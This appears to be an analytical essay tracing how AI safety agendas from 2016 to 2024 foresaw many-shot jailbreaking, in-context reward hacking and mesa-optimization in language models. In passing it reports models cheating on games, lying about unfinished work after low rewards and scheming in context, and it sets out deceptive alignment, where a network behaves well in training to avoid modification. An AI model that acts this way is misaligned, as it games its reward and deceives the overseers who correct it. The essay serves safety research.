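- Reward hacking: it earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its vision.
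- Scalable oversight: it has to tell lost phones from sweet wrappers, but people can check its choices only now and then.
- Unsafe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned its methods in an office and uses them on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists six causes of reward hacking, of which feedback loops are closest to the in-context kind. Its example is a system that shows popular adverts in larger type. Larger type attracts more clicks, which make those adverts more popular still, so a brief burst of interest can turn into permanent dominance even if the rule linking popularity to type size never changes. The system's output alters its next input, as a model's earlier attempts do in in-context reward hacking. But the advertising rule only amplifies what it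 already does, while a language model can use the record of its attempts to find a new way to cheat. Jacob Steinhardt was an author of both the 2016 paper and the 2024 paper that named in-context reward hacking.

Amodei and colleagues also expected an agent that had found an easy hack to keep using it, as models did in 2026 once they had opened the Wordle solution file. They proposed that developers monitor "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that an honest agent would leave alone. The hidden solutions in those 2026 games work in much the same way. Because a trip wire detects behavior, it works whether the cheating comes from the weights or from the context.

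For distributional shift, they imagined a model trained on inputs from one distribution, p₀, and deployed on inputs from another, p*. A common simplifying assumption is

```
p₀(x) ≠ p*(x)          the mix of inputs changes
p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x)  the right output for a given input does not
```

Many-shot jailbreaking fits this scheme if x stands for everything in the context window. The model should refuse a harmful request whether or not 256 bad examples come before it, but safety training contained few inputs with so many bad examples. One standard correction multiplies the importance of each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that inputs common in deployment count for more. This cannot help with an attack that is absent from the training data, because there is no example to multiply. They also suggested training on several different distributions in the hope that the model would cope with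 a new one. That is closer to what worked in 2025, when Ackerman and Panickssery added long attacks to a small model's training data.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes a different failure from many-shot jailbreaking. Its typical case is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that mishears noisy ones and remains confident in its mistakes. The paper also mentions that a language model might confidently output offensive text. But a many-shot jailbreak doesn't confuse the model, which competently follows the pattern in the examples. A reader of the 2016 paper could have worked out that unusual inputs need testing, but could hardly have worked out that the test should be a long series of bad answers.

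The five problems also did not include deliberate attacks. Amodei and colleagues covered only accidents, and near the end they named "security" and "abuse" as related subjects, with one question about each. They mentioned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gives the wrong output, only as a weakness of learned reward functions.

### MIRI's eight topics

A month later, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed eight topics from MIRI. The list overlaps a good deal with the earlier one but is more speculative, because the researchers wanted solutions that would still work for systems far more capable than any that existed then.

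Taylor and colleagues treated reward hacking as a problem of defining goals. A system told to put a sandwich in a room may find it easier to fool the camera, the scale and the person who presses the reward button. They argued that all reward hacking could be seen as a failure to give the system a goal about the world instead of one about its sensors. This also applies to the college essays of 2024, because the author model's goal was in effect a mark from the judge.

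Their topic of "inductive ambiguity identification" comes closest to the problem of goals acquired from examples. They retell an old parable about a network that the US army trained to distinguish American from Soviet tanks. The photographs of Soviet tanks were all from sunny days and those of American tanks from cloudy days, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The examples were correct but fit two rules, as Gopher's ten sums did in 2022.

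One remedy they discuss is a method called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every rule that still fits its data, answers only when all of these rules agree, and otherwise asks a person. Two rules for the number of questions to ask the user fitted Gopher's sums and its behaviour on sums with one or three letters. Applied to them, the method gives:

| Letters in the new sum | "Ask for each unknown" | "The same, but ask at least once" | KWIK learner |
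|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 question | 1 question | Proceeds |
| 3 | 3 questions | 3 questions | Proceeds |
| 0 | 0 questions | 1 question | Asks a person which is right |

This method would have caught Gopher's error before it happened. So the 2016 text does better on the test of remedies than one might expect, at least in principle. In practice, efficient methods of this kind existed only for very simple sets of rules, and their guarantees were useful only if one of the rules was correct. Nobody can list all the rules that a large language model might infer from its prompt.

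Taylor and colleagues were writing about ambiguity in training data, including in their passage on imitating people. They imagined a system that learns from pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) to answer ordinary-language questions as a particular person would. Millière used nearly the same notation for a few-shot prompt in 2023. The pairs described in 2016 train the system before anyone uses it, whereas the user supplies the pairs in a prompt.

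They did see that a system's situation could change after training, and that the data it receives in operation may depend on its own behaviour. For instance, the Soviets might start to disguise their tanks, or spammers might reword their messages to get past a filter. But the classifier itself doesn't change in these examples.

In one respect, MIRI's researchers wanted goals to come from the user after training. *New paper* (2016), MIRI's post announcing the agenda, explains that the agenda's first three topics concern "act-based agents", hypothetical systems that act on what their users want in the short term. The researchers hoped this would make such systems safer by reducing their autonomy. A chatbot that follows its latest instructions roughly approximates such an agent. But the experiments on goals from the prompt show that it can treat text from someone else as what its user wants.

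### Small worlds and learned rewards

DeepMind researchers Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned some of these problems into tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The tests are simple environments on grids of at most ten by ten cells. In each environment, the agent receives a reward, while a separate performance score that it never sees measures what the designers want. One environment recreates the boat race, in which an agent could collect its reward without completing the course.

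Two of the environments involve behaviour that depends on the agent's input or on an event during the episode. In the "absent supervisor" environment, the agent can see whether a supervisor is present, and it loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only if one is. Once trained, an agent with fixed weights may therefore take the longer route when the supervisor is present and the shortcut otherwise. This counts as in-context learning under the wide, behavioural definition, and it resembles the fine-tuned models of 2026 that misbehaved only when a question mentioned fishing. But the agent learned both routes in training and could not learn a new one from anything it saw afterwards.

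In the "whisky and gold" environment, an agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 points can stop for a flask of whisky worth 5. Drinking it makes 90 percent of the agent's later moves random, so it has trouble reaching the gold. The whisky changes the agent's behaviour for the rest of the episode with no new training. However, it does this by altering a setting in the agent's program, not by affecting how the network interprets its input. Leike and colleagues reasonably classed the problem as self-modification.

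The design of the distributional shift environment effectively ruled out in-context learning. An agent was trained to cross a bridge over lava, then tested with the bridge moved by one cell. Leike and colleagues stressed that the agent should not train on many variants of this world, because the test would then no longer require much generalization. Another group at DeepMind had used training on many variants to make agents learn in context the year before. Leike and colleagues also tested only two agents, A2C and Rainbow, whose small networks carried no memory from one step to the next, so neither could have learned a new task within an episode.

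One solution that "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) suggested for its lava world was an agent that senses the lava and adjusts its path as it goes. At the time, a system's ability to respond to its current input looked like protection against unfamiliar conditions. It often is, but many-shot jailbreaking exploits the same ability.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) then set out a plan for teaching agents what people want. The plan relies on a reward model that learns from the user's feedback to score the agent's behaviour, much as in today's safety training.

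The mathematics of the plan is general enough to include in-context learning. It defines the agent's policy as a rule for choosing the next action given the whole history so far:

```
2018 policy:       π(next action | all earlier actions and observations)
Language model:    p(next output | context, weights)
```

A policy of this form can behave differently after every observation without any change to the weights. The plan's argument that a suitable reward function must exist also allows for this. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as its user wants. If H is not empty, aligned behaviour maximizes a function that rewards only histories in H. H includes histories in which the agent refuses after 256 bad examples. The difficulty is that training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible histories, and Leike and colleagues acknowledged that both the reward model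 and the agent might generalize badly.

They also came close to describing the harm. Their examples of unacceptable outcomes included emails that a personal assistant should never write, and they said an agent must not produce such outcomes when given unfamiliar or hostile inputs. They used the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward an agent was given and the one its behaviour appears to pursue. A goal picked up from a prompt would produce such a gap, but the causes they listed were mostly shortcomings of training, such as too little exploration or rewards that are too rare.

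Their main evidence on reward hacking came from Atari games. They reproduced a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained a new agent against a reward model that no longer changed. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its true score in the game collapsed. Only the agent's weights changed in that experiment, whereas in the 2024 essay experiment the marks drifted apart even though the weights of both author and judge were fixed. Their preferred remedy in 2018, continuing to collect human feedback so that people can spot and correct hacks, would help in both cases.

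### A trained system that stays as it is

In most of this work, developers give a system an objective during training and then deploy the result. There were partial exceptions. Amodei and colleagues mentioned systems that cycle continually between learning and deployment, and Leike and colleagues wanted users to keep giving feedback while the agent trained. In both cases, though, further learning meant further training, which developers control. Researchers considered that inputs might be strange or hostile, and that a system might misread or exploit them, but not that it might learn new ways to behave from them.

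The 2018 plan also assumed that alignment meant getting a single agent to follow the intentions of a single user. Many-shot jailbreaking hardly counts as a failure in that setting, because the attacker is usually the user, and the model does what the user wants. It becomes an alignment failure once a company trains a model to refuse some of its users' requests. The 2024 agenda by Anwar and colleagues accordingly defines alignment by the developer's intentions.

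### Agendas written for language models

After GPT-3, safety researchers began to write about large models directly. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Kenton and colleagues, dealt only with language models but focused on objectives that designers had accidentally misspecified. It cites earlier research on the toxic text that such models produce in response to prompts, so the effect of the input was already a familiar idea. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, justified a new list of problems partly by the unexpected abilities of recent large models. It grouped the field's problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety". Two of its four authors, Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on the 2016 list.

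*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey by Ji and colleagues, divides alignment training into learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. A model that learns bad behaviour from its context arguably fits under either heading, because the feedback is in the prompt and the prompt is unlike the training data.

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) put in-context learning first among the 18 challenges in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. They argue that because it is a black box, nobody can predict well how a prompt will change a model in use, and so nobody can rule out that it will get around safeguards or bring out a dangerous ability. They cite the many-shot jailbreaking study, published the same month, as an example.

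Part of the chapter covers competing theories of how in-context learning works. One family of theories treats it as retrieving patterns stored during training, and another treats it as a form of mesa-optimization. Anwar and colleagues found the pattern theories incomplete because these theories deal only with learning from worked examples. Models also learn in context from criticism, explanations and the results of their own actions, and they can learn several tasks one after another. This omission is serious for safety because in-context reward hacking depends on such feedback.

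They also asked which behaviours a prompt can produce at all. In the extreme case, a model M with fixed weights would be a universal approximator in context. For every continuous function f and every margin of error ε > 0, there would be a prompt c such that

```
|M(c, x) − f(x)| < ε   for every input x in the chosen range
```

The right prompt could then make the model behave in any way, including ways its developers had trained it to avoid. Earlier work had achieved this only by storing every possible function in the weights, which would require an impossibly large model. In 2024, Petrov and colleagues showed that a fairly small transformer can do it without storing all those functions. Anwar and colleagues concluded that a model of realistic size could be impossible to safeguard.

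That is true, but the proof shows only that some dangerous settings of the weights exist, not that every useful setting is dangerous. It uses weights set by hand and prompts of unrealistic length, and nobody knows whether ordinary training leads to such weights. Later experiments suggest that real models are more limited, since the lists of cities and bird names that Berczi and colleagues put in prompts had essentially no effect.

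Other open questions concern where the ability comes from and how strong it is. Experiments on small models had linked it to properties of the training data, such as a wide variety of tasks, but it was unclear which of these properties matter in ordinary text. Studies of individual tasks had found a few components that seem to carry a compact description of the task through the network, and others in the later layers that copy wrong answers from the examples. There was also evidence that context overrides what a model learned in training more readily in larger models, and that training a model to follow instructions reduces this effect. Anwar and colleagues hoped that developers might learn to adjust the strength of in-context learning. The many-shot study gives some reason for caution, since further safety training did not weaken the effect of each additional example.

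The chapter ends with eight research questions, each meant to be large enough for a doctoral dissertation. Researchers were still working on some of them in 2026, when *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* examined how in-context learning works.

### What the lists can and cannot show

The table compares the five documents that describe their problems in most detail. An entry in plain words names the older or broader problem that a concern would fall under.

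| Document | Many-shot jailbreaking | In-context reward hacking | Harmful goals from the prompt | In-context learning as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Distributional shift | Reward hacking, especially feedback loops | Absent | Absent |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Hostile changes in the data | Goals about sensors instead of the world | Ambiguous examples | Not among its eight topics |
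| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | Distributional shift, adversaries | Reward gaming | Not among its eight problems | Not among its eight problems |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Hostile inputs | Reward hacking | Reward-result gap | Not among its five challenges |
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | **Named** | Reward hacking by language-model agents | Goals that natural language leaves unclear | **Named** |

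The table overstates how much the early documents foresaw, because distributional shift is broad enough to cover nearly any failure after training. A stricter standard is whether a reader could have worked out what to test. By that standard, in-context reward hacking was the best foreseen. The 2016 account of feedback loops describes a fixed rule whose output returns as its input, and a reader could fairly easily have thought to run such a loop and compare the score with the real result. The account of ambiguous examples comes second, although it would have led the reader to examine training data. The warnings about hostile inputs identified a danger but did not suggest that the system might learn from its input.

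A problem's absence from an agenda is harder to interpret. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they had left out several problems, including interpretability and scalable oversight, only because these were difficult to build as gridworlds. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments at the time, and according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), they drew their five problems from a body of 170 papers. Anwar and colleagues similarly preferred problems that were not speculative, a criterion that no longer excluded in-context learning in 2024. They also claimed that language models raise many new challenges missing from earlier agendas, but anyone introducing a new agenda has a reason to say so, and their own list includes reward hacking and jailbreaks.

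Some of the people who wrote the early lists certainly knew that a network could learn with its weights fixed. John Schulman co-wrote the 2016 list in June and the *RL²* paper in November. Pedro Ortega helped build the gridworlds in 2017 and in 2019 led the report that warned of "undesirable emergent properties" in systems that learn to learn. They probably left the phenomenon out because they did not yet regard it as a danger, which would have been a natural view when the agents that learned this way could only pull levers and explore small mazes.

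## What did the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization predict?

In June 2019, eleven months before GPT-3, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which examined what could go wrong if training produced a network that ran its own optimization process. The paper directly discussed the agents of 2016. Of the safety work before GPT-3, it probably has the best claim to have foreseen in-context learning as a danger. Vladimir Mikulik, one of its five authors, later led the 2020 study that compared trained agents with Bayes-optimal ones.

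### An optimizer inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A training algorithm fits the definition because it searches through settings of the weights for one with a low loss. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most trained networks are like the bottle cap in that training has optimized them, but they do not optimize anything themselves.

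If training does produce a network that searches, there are two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training algorithm, and its criterion, such as a loss or a reward, is the base objective. The network is the mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results during training. In symbols:

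```
θ*  = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]
π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]
```

As before, θ is the weights, π is a policy and E is an average, while "argmax" means the choice that makes the following expression largest. In the first line, training picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective, O_base. The second line describes a network that picks the policy scoring best on its own objective, O_mesa. Training scores only the policy, so two networks with different mesa-objectives get the same score if they behave alike in training. The inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the programmers want.

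Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written about a similar idea, "optimization daemons", a term that came out of discussions of humans and evolution. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people care about food and company and may decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues kept the analogy but wanted to replace the term because they thought it made the problem sound too human. In their sense, a mesa-optimizer is a network running a certain kind of algorithm, with no separate agent inside it.

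### Red doors and deceptive alignment

Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so an agent that aims for anything red scores just as well as one that aims for doors. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the blue door, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it robustly aligned, or to the red objects, in which case they call it pseudo-aligned. The pseudo-aligned agent can still navigate well, but it pursues the wrong goal. A CoinRun agent later failed in much the same way when it ran past its coin to the end of the level.

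In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger guessed that proxies account for at least half of all pseudo-alignment. One of the 2019 paper's examples of a proxy is a robot whose mesa-objective is to maximize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. The robot cleans floors as long as they are the easiest source of dust, but when it finds a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil.

The worst case in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a network with the wrong objective behaves well in training to avoid being modified. In a simple example, a network is run five times in a small grid world, and training can change its weights only after the first run and after the second. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the network's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over all five runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective, and it reaches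 B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and to B on the rest, it reaches B three times.

Deceptive alignment requires a mesa-optimizer to have an objective that extends across weight updates, some knowledge of the base objective, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. "Risks from Learned Optimization" presents this as a hypothetical risk and says that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

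### When would training produce a mesa-optimizer?

Much of the paper concerns the conditions that would favour learned search, and diverse tasks come first. A few fixed rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network has no need to search. Chess has too many positions for rules prepared in advance, whereas a program that searches during play has to deal only with the position in front of it. Hubinger and colleagues express the trade-off in a toy model:

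```
x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x))/N + x ],   with f(x) no larger than P
```

- N is the number of different tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the total optimization power that training applies, measured in bits. One bit is enough to halve the set of policies still under consideration.
- x is the optimization power that the trained network applies while it runs, to whichever task it faces.
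- f(x) is the power that training must spend to produce a network capable of x.
- x* is the value of x that brings the most power to bear on each task.

Training uses f(x) of its total optimization power, P, to produce a network that can do an amount x of optimization itself. Training must divide the remaining P − f(x) among all N tasks, while the network can apply all of x to the task it faces.

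As an invented example, let P = 1000 and f(x) = x². Raising x slightly takes 2x/N bits of preparation away from each task for every bit it adds at run time, so raising x helps until 2x/N = 1, which gives x* = N/2. This holds until N is about 63. Beyond that, x* stays at its maximum of about 31.6, the square root of 1000, because training has no power left to use.

| Tasks (N) | Best x | Bits per task from training | Total bits per task | Total if x = 0 |
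|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

Work at run time hardly helps when there are ten tasks, but it more than triples the total when there are a hundred. With a hundred tasks, the network does best if training is devoted entirely to improving its ability to work things out at run time.

The model makes several doubtful assumptions, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it ignores the overlap between real tasks, which means that what a network learns about one usually helps with others. More important for the history of in-context learning, the formula doesn't require the network to supply its x bits by searching. A bandit agent that works out which lever is better by counting its wins also does useful work at run time. The argument therefore supports in-context learning at least as well as it supports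 mesa-optimization, and it leaves open what objective the network would have.

Hubinger himself applied the argument to language models in the AXRP interview. He said that with so many possible tasks, a system should work out at run time which one it faces, and he gave the example of people using prompts to locate tasks in GPT-3. GPT-3 had already been out for nine months, so his example shows how well the 2019 reasoning fits language models but does not count as a prediction.

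The other conditions also fit language models rather well:

- **Compression.** Training tends to favour simple networks, and a general search procedure can be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a method for finding paths, so even training on a single maze could produce a solver for all of them.
- **Modelling people.** A network that predicts people has to reason about beings who pursue goals, and it might reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself. Hubinger and colleagues extended this to any task for which people generated the training data. That covers almost all the text that GPT-3 learned to predict, although they did not mention text.
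- **Memory.** A network that can store intermediate results has more time to compute. Recurrent networks have this ability within an episode. The paper describes an architecture with memory across episodes as completely hypothetical, which is odd, because *RL²* already kept its hidden state through several episodes of the same task. They may have meant a memory that lasts from one task to the next.

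### The case that it foresaw in-context learning

Hubinger and colleagues cite both 2016 papers on meta-reinforcement learning and consider that research the closest to producing mesa-optimizers. So they knew that a network could learn with its weights fixed, and they connected this to a safety problem, which no agenda from 2016 to 2018 had done.

It is less certain that the 2016 agents were mesa-optimizers. On AXRP, Hubinger again named *RL²* as the nearest example but said nobody could look inside the network to check whether it was searching. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a reply to the paper, gives a reason for doubt. Demski distinguishes selection, in which a system can try many options before choosing one, from control, in which it gets only one path and every step has consequences. A guided missile can track its target and steer by a formula without comparing plans, so it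 would have no goal under the 2019 paper's definition. Demski classes the bandit problem as control because each pull has real consequences. A controller may still search internally, but a bandit agent could choose its pulls by updating estimates and following a learned rule.

Hubinger and colleagues also write that learned optimization could in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive system, not only in reinforcement learning. Two years later, on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger described how a language model might generate several possible continuations of a text and choose among them. He thought mesa-optimization was less likely in language models than in reinforcement learning, but not unlikely.

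Hubinger and colleagues come closest to describing a goal taken from a prompt when they discuss how a network learns the base objective. Weight changes can build the objective into the network, which they call internalization. Information about the objective can also arrive through the network's input while it runs. If the mesa-objective then "points to" that information, so that the network pursues whatever it has found the base objective to be, they call the network corrigibly aligned. To take an invented example, a kitchen robot's weights might contain no rule about where cups belong, only a tendency to find out how its trainers score a tidy kitchen and to aim for that.

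*Risks from Learned Optimization* predicted that a network that works out its objective from its surroundings would have a shorter description, because the surroundings supply part of the objective, but would need more time to work it out. A chatbot that reads its task from a system prompt involves a similar tradeoff. One network can serve thousands of purposes without its developers having to build any of them into the weights.

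Hubinger's 2019 follow-up post, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, comes even closer to prompting. It suggests testing whether GPT-2 can play chess, or a new game absent from its training data, after being given the rules. This is in-context learning under the wide definition, proposed as an experiment on a language model several months before GPT-3. Success would have suggested that the model had learned some kind of search. The post does not discuss what might happen if someone malicious supplied the rules.

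### An objective in the weights or in the prompt

The strongest evidence against foresight is a sentence near the beginning of the paper, which states that a network's mesa-objective is determined "entirely by its internal workings". The mathematics agrees, since O_mesa depends only on the weights θ. If c again stands for the context, the two possibilities are:

```
objective fixed in the weights:   O_mesa(π | θ)
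objective read from the prompt:   O_mesa(π | θ, c)
```

If a network's objective is in its weights, developers who could read the weights would know what the network will pursue before anyone uses it. When the objective comes from the prompt instead, the weights contain only a way of finding an objective, so the same network may try to increase profit in one conversation and reduce emissions in the next.

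On the AXRP podcast, the host asked Hubinger whether a person who plans the year and then plans a game of Go contains two optimizers. Hubinger thought not, because if the same machinery does both, it is one optimizer that pursues different things at different times.

Corrigible alignment weakens the contrast, because a network's internal workings can direct it to its input to find an objective. But such a network looks for the objective that its trainers used, and Hubinger and colleagues describe no case in which someone supplies a different one. They do not mention prompts or language models, and they refer to users only in the phrase "user-definable transformations", in a passage on checking software. They do describe an objective learned through the input as potentially less stable than one built in by training. They warn that the network might therefore only pretend to share the objective,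 but they do not consider that an outsider might replace it.

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* turns the contrast into a test. Train an agent that receives its previous reward as an input, then alter that input after training and see what the agent pursues:

| Where the goal comes from | Performance on the original reward | Performance on the altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good, or poor if the change confuses the agent | Poor |
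| The input | Poor | Good |

This resembles the test with a false reward signal that Wang and colleagues could have run on their bandit agents in 2016. It also meets the standard of telling readers what to test, at least on whether an input can redirect an agent. Hubinger wanted to learn how to train corrigible systems and avoid deceptive ones, and his post does not treat redirection itself as a threat.

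Menon and colleagues' simulated fund shows a gap in the scheme. Some models kept maximising profits after a new system prompt told them to cut emissions. The table above would place that goal in the weights, but it had come from the earlier prompt. Deleting the record of their trades before changing the prompt would help show where the goal was.

It is also unclear whether the paper got the timing right. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought that producing it sooner would take an artificial set-up. Less than a year later, GPT-3 learned in context after ordinary training on text. If that was mesa-optimization, it came sooner than they expected. Otherwise, their timing may still be right, but they predicted something other than in-context learning.

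### How the predictions match the three concerns

Many-shot jailbreaking matches the paper's predictions least well. Hubinger and colleagues do list attacks with hostile inputs, longer running times and additional memories among the ways deployment may differ from training, and a jailbreak with 256 examples involves at least the hostile input. But they say these differences matter because a deceptive network could use them to recognise that training has ended. Such a network already has a bad objective and needs only a cue, whereas the examples in a many-shot jailbreak supply the bad behaviour itself.

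Adversarial training, one of the remedies proposed in "Risks from Learned Optimization", still applies. It means drawing training situations from a very wide range and looking for those that would reveal a wrong objective. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning on long attacks followed a similar idea. The 2019 paper also warns that adversarial training gets exponentially harder as the base objective becomes more complicated. On AXRP, Hubinger added that a network can often recognise an unusual situation more easily than its trainers can produce one. His argument concerns deceptive networks, but developers who try to cover every possible long prompt face a related problem. Inspecting the weights for a hidden objective would do little against the attack, because a network can follow the pattern in its prompt without having such an objective.

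A closer and less obvious counterpart to in-context reward hacking is what the paper calls suboptimality alignment. A misaligned network may at first have found only one simple strategy, which happens to suit its designers. It behaves well until it has run long enough to find a more complicated strategy that serves its own objective better, and its weights need not change for this to happen. The models that first reported an unfinished checklist honestly, then lied about it after reflecting on their low rewards, followed much the same course. A reader in 2019 could have concluded that a system needs testing over long runs, but the paper does not describe a score that is fed back to the network as input and drives the change.

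Solving inner alignment would not prevent in-context reward hacking. A model that faithfully pursues the score in its prompt will still exploit a faulty test, because the fault lies in the objective it received. A more useful suggestion from Hubinger and colleagues is to limit a network's access to information about the base objective. They meant this to make deception harder, and doubted it would always be possible. It would also weaken the loop behind this hacking, since a model that never sees its score has less to exploit. But a programming agent needs to see at least some test results to correct its mistakes.

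The paper is about trained systems that competently pursue something their developers did not choose. A harmful goal picked up from the prompt is the concern that most resembles this. The maze with red doors also has the same structure as Gopher's ten sums, because the examples fit more than one goal, but the maze examples shape the weights while the sums were in the prompt. More varied examples help in both cases, but developers control only the training examples.

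The paper's account of deceptive alignment applies less well to in-context learning. It requires a goal that extends across weight updates, and a goal that comes from a prompt normally disappears with the context. A model may still hide such a goal while the context lasts, as in the 2024 experiments on in-context scheming, but it would be hiding the goal from the people supervising it during the task rather than trying to preserve it through training.

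Remedies based on a network's internals would also need to change. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that training might one day select networks partly by inspecting how they work. An inspection before release cannot find a goal that a user will write next week, so developers would have to examine the activations while the model runs. They could instead try to build the right objective so firmly into the weights that no input could alter it. In the paper's terms, such a model would be internally aligned, with no incentive to change its objective in response to new information. It would resist a malicious prompt, but if it resisted every goal in a prompt, it would also ignore an ordinary user who asked it to do something new.

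## Is in-context learning a case of mesa-optimization?

Hubinger and colleagues warned about mesa-optimizers, so their warnings apply to GPT-3 and its successors only if a model that learns from its prompt is a mesa-optimizer. Users of AI safety forums began arguing about this in August 2020, three months after GPT-3 appeared. Experiments on small transformers have since provided much better evidence, though most of it comes from models that predict numbers instead of words.

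### The forum debate of 2020

The debate began with a reader's notes on an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, who had worked on its meta-reinforcement-learning agents. Botvinick said his group had trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks and found that a second learning algorithm had emerged inside it, as if "out of thin air". Many readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimization was common and hard to avoid, and the notes became the forum's most upvoted post up to then.

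The main critic replied that the result followed from elementary reinforcement-learning theory. If an agent cannot observe something important, such as which lever gives the most reward, any good policy must depend on what the agent has seen so far. An agent playing Pong also chooses its moves based on the ball's position, and nobody calls that a second learning algorithm. Bandits seem different only because researchers have long studied rules for playing them and call those rules learning algorithms. On this view, the experiment gave almost no evidence about whether the weights encoded a search. An editor who had featured the notes then withdrew the endorsement.

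A later post asked why people cited the reinforcement-learning agents as mesa-optimizers but said little about GPT-3, which also improved with its weights fixed. One possible reason was that GPT-3 has no hidden state to carry from one token to the next. But a transformer has the whole text available at every step, so it can recompute whatever a recurrent network would have stored. The remaining difference is that a recurrent network produces its own hidden state, whereas people can write much of a language model's context, as attackers do in many-shot jailbreaking.

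Another possible reason was that GPT-3 merely predicts well. The post used the weather to show how hard it is to separate prediction from learning. Suppose rain in some place always lasts two days. A model that predicts a second wet day after the first has learned a fact about the climate. Now suppose each wet day makes the next one more likely. The model's forecasts for rainy spells improve with each wet day it sees, which looks like learning from examples. If the pattern keeps changing, a good forecaster has to work out the current pattern from the recent record. It then behaves much like a general learning algorithm, but there is no clear point at which prediction turned into learning.

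Other participants argued that predicting text requires learning from the prompt. The training algorithm changes the weights only after the model makes its prediction, so the model must work out anything it needs to know before then. To predict what someone will write next, it often has to infer what that person is trying to do. The reply was that a model can learn in this everyday sense without containing a second reinforcement-learning algorithm. For example, GPT-3 probably recognised that the text called for arithmetic, rather than learning arithmetic from a few sums.

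### Search and control

Much of the disagreement in the 2020 debate was about whether a trained network compares options or responds to its input by a rule, as a thermostat does. This is Demski's distinction between selection and control, applied to processes inside the network.

Consider again the bandit agent that has won three times in four pulls of the left lever and has never tried the right one. It could choose its next pull in either way:

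```
search:   imagine the possible plans → estimate the reward of each → follow the best
control:  count wins and pulls → add a bonus for an untried lever → pull the higher
```

Both procedures may lead the model to try the right lever, so we could not tell from its choices alone which one it uses. The 2019 definition of mesa-optimization covers the model only if it uses search.

A complicated controller can reproduce a searcher's decisions even though it does not compare plans by their consequences, and in that case it would be just as dangerous. Some participants in the debate therefore saw no reason to limit the concern to search.

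Gradient descent keeps a single candidate and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces an error, so it does not fit neatly under either heading. Hubinger and colleagues still count it as optimization. If a transformer runs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, there is a strong case for calling it a mesa-optimizer in their sense.

### How attention can take a gradient step

Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict y when x is 3. Take the simplest possible rule, y = wx. Its error on the examples is

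```
L(w) = ½(1w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)²
```

Gradient descent starts with a guess, here w = 0, and moves w against the slope of the error. The slope at 0 is −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10, so a step of size 0.1 raises w to 1, and the prediction for x = 3 becomes 3. The rule y = 2x fits both examples and gives 6, so one step moves the prediction halfway from 0 to 6.

A transformer can do the same calculation with attention, the operation through which information passes between tokens. Attention compares the current token with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier tokens, weighted by how well they match. In its simplest form, linear attention, the match is just a product:

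```
gradient step:     [0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2)] × 3    = 1 × 3          = 3
linear attention:  0.1 × [2×(1×3) + 4×(2×3)]  = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3
```

The two lines differ only in the order of multiplication. Gradient descent computes w and then applies it to the new input. Attention compares the new input with each example's x and uses the result to weight that example's y, without ever computing w.

A second layer can take another step if the first layer also subtracts its prediction for each example from that example's y. With w = 1, this leaves 1 and 2. The second layer therefore adds 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5, the same as after a second gradient step. A third layer brings it to 5.25.

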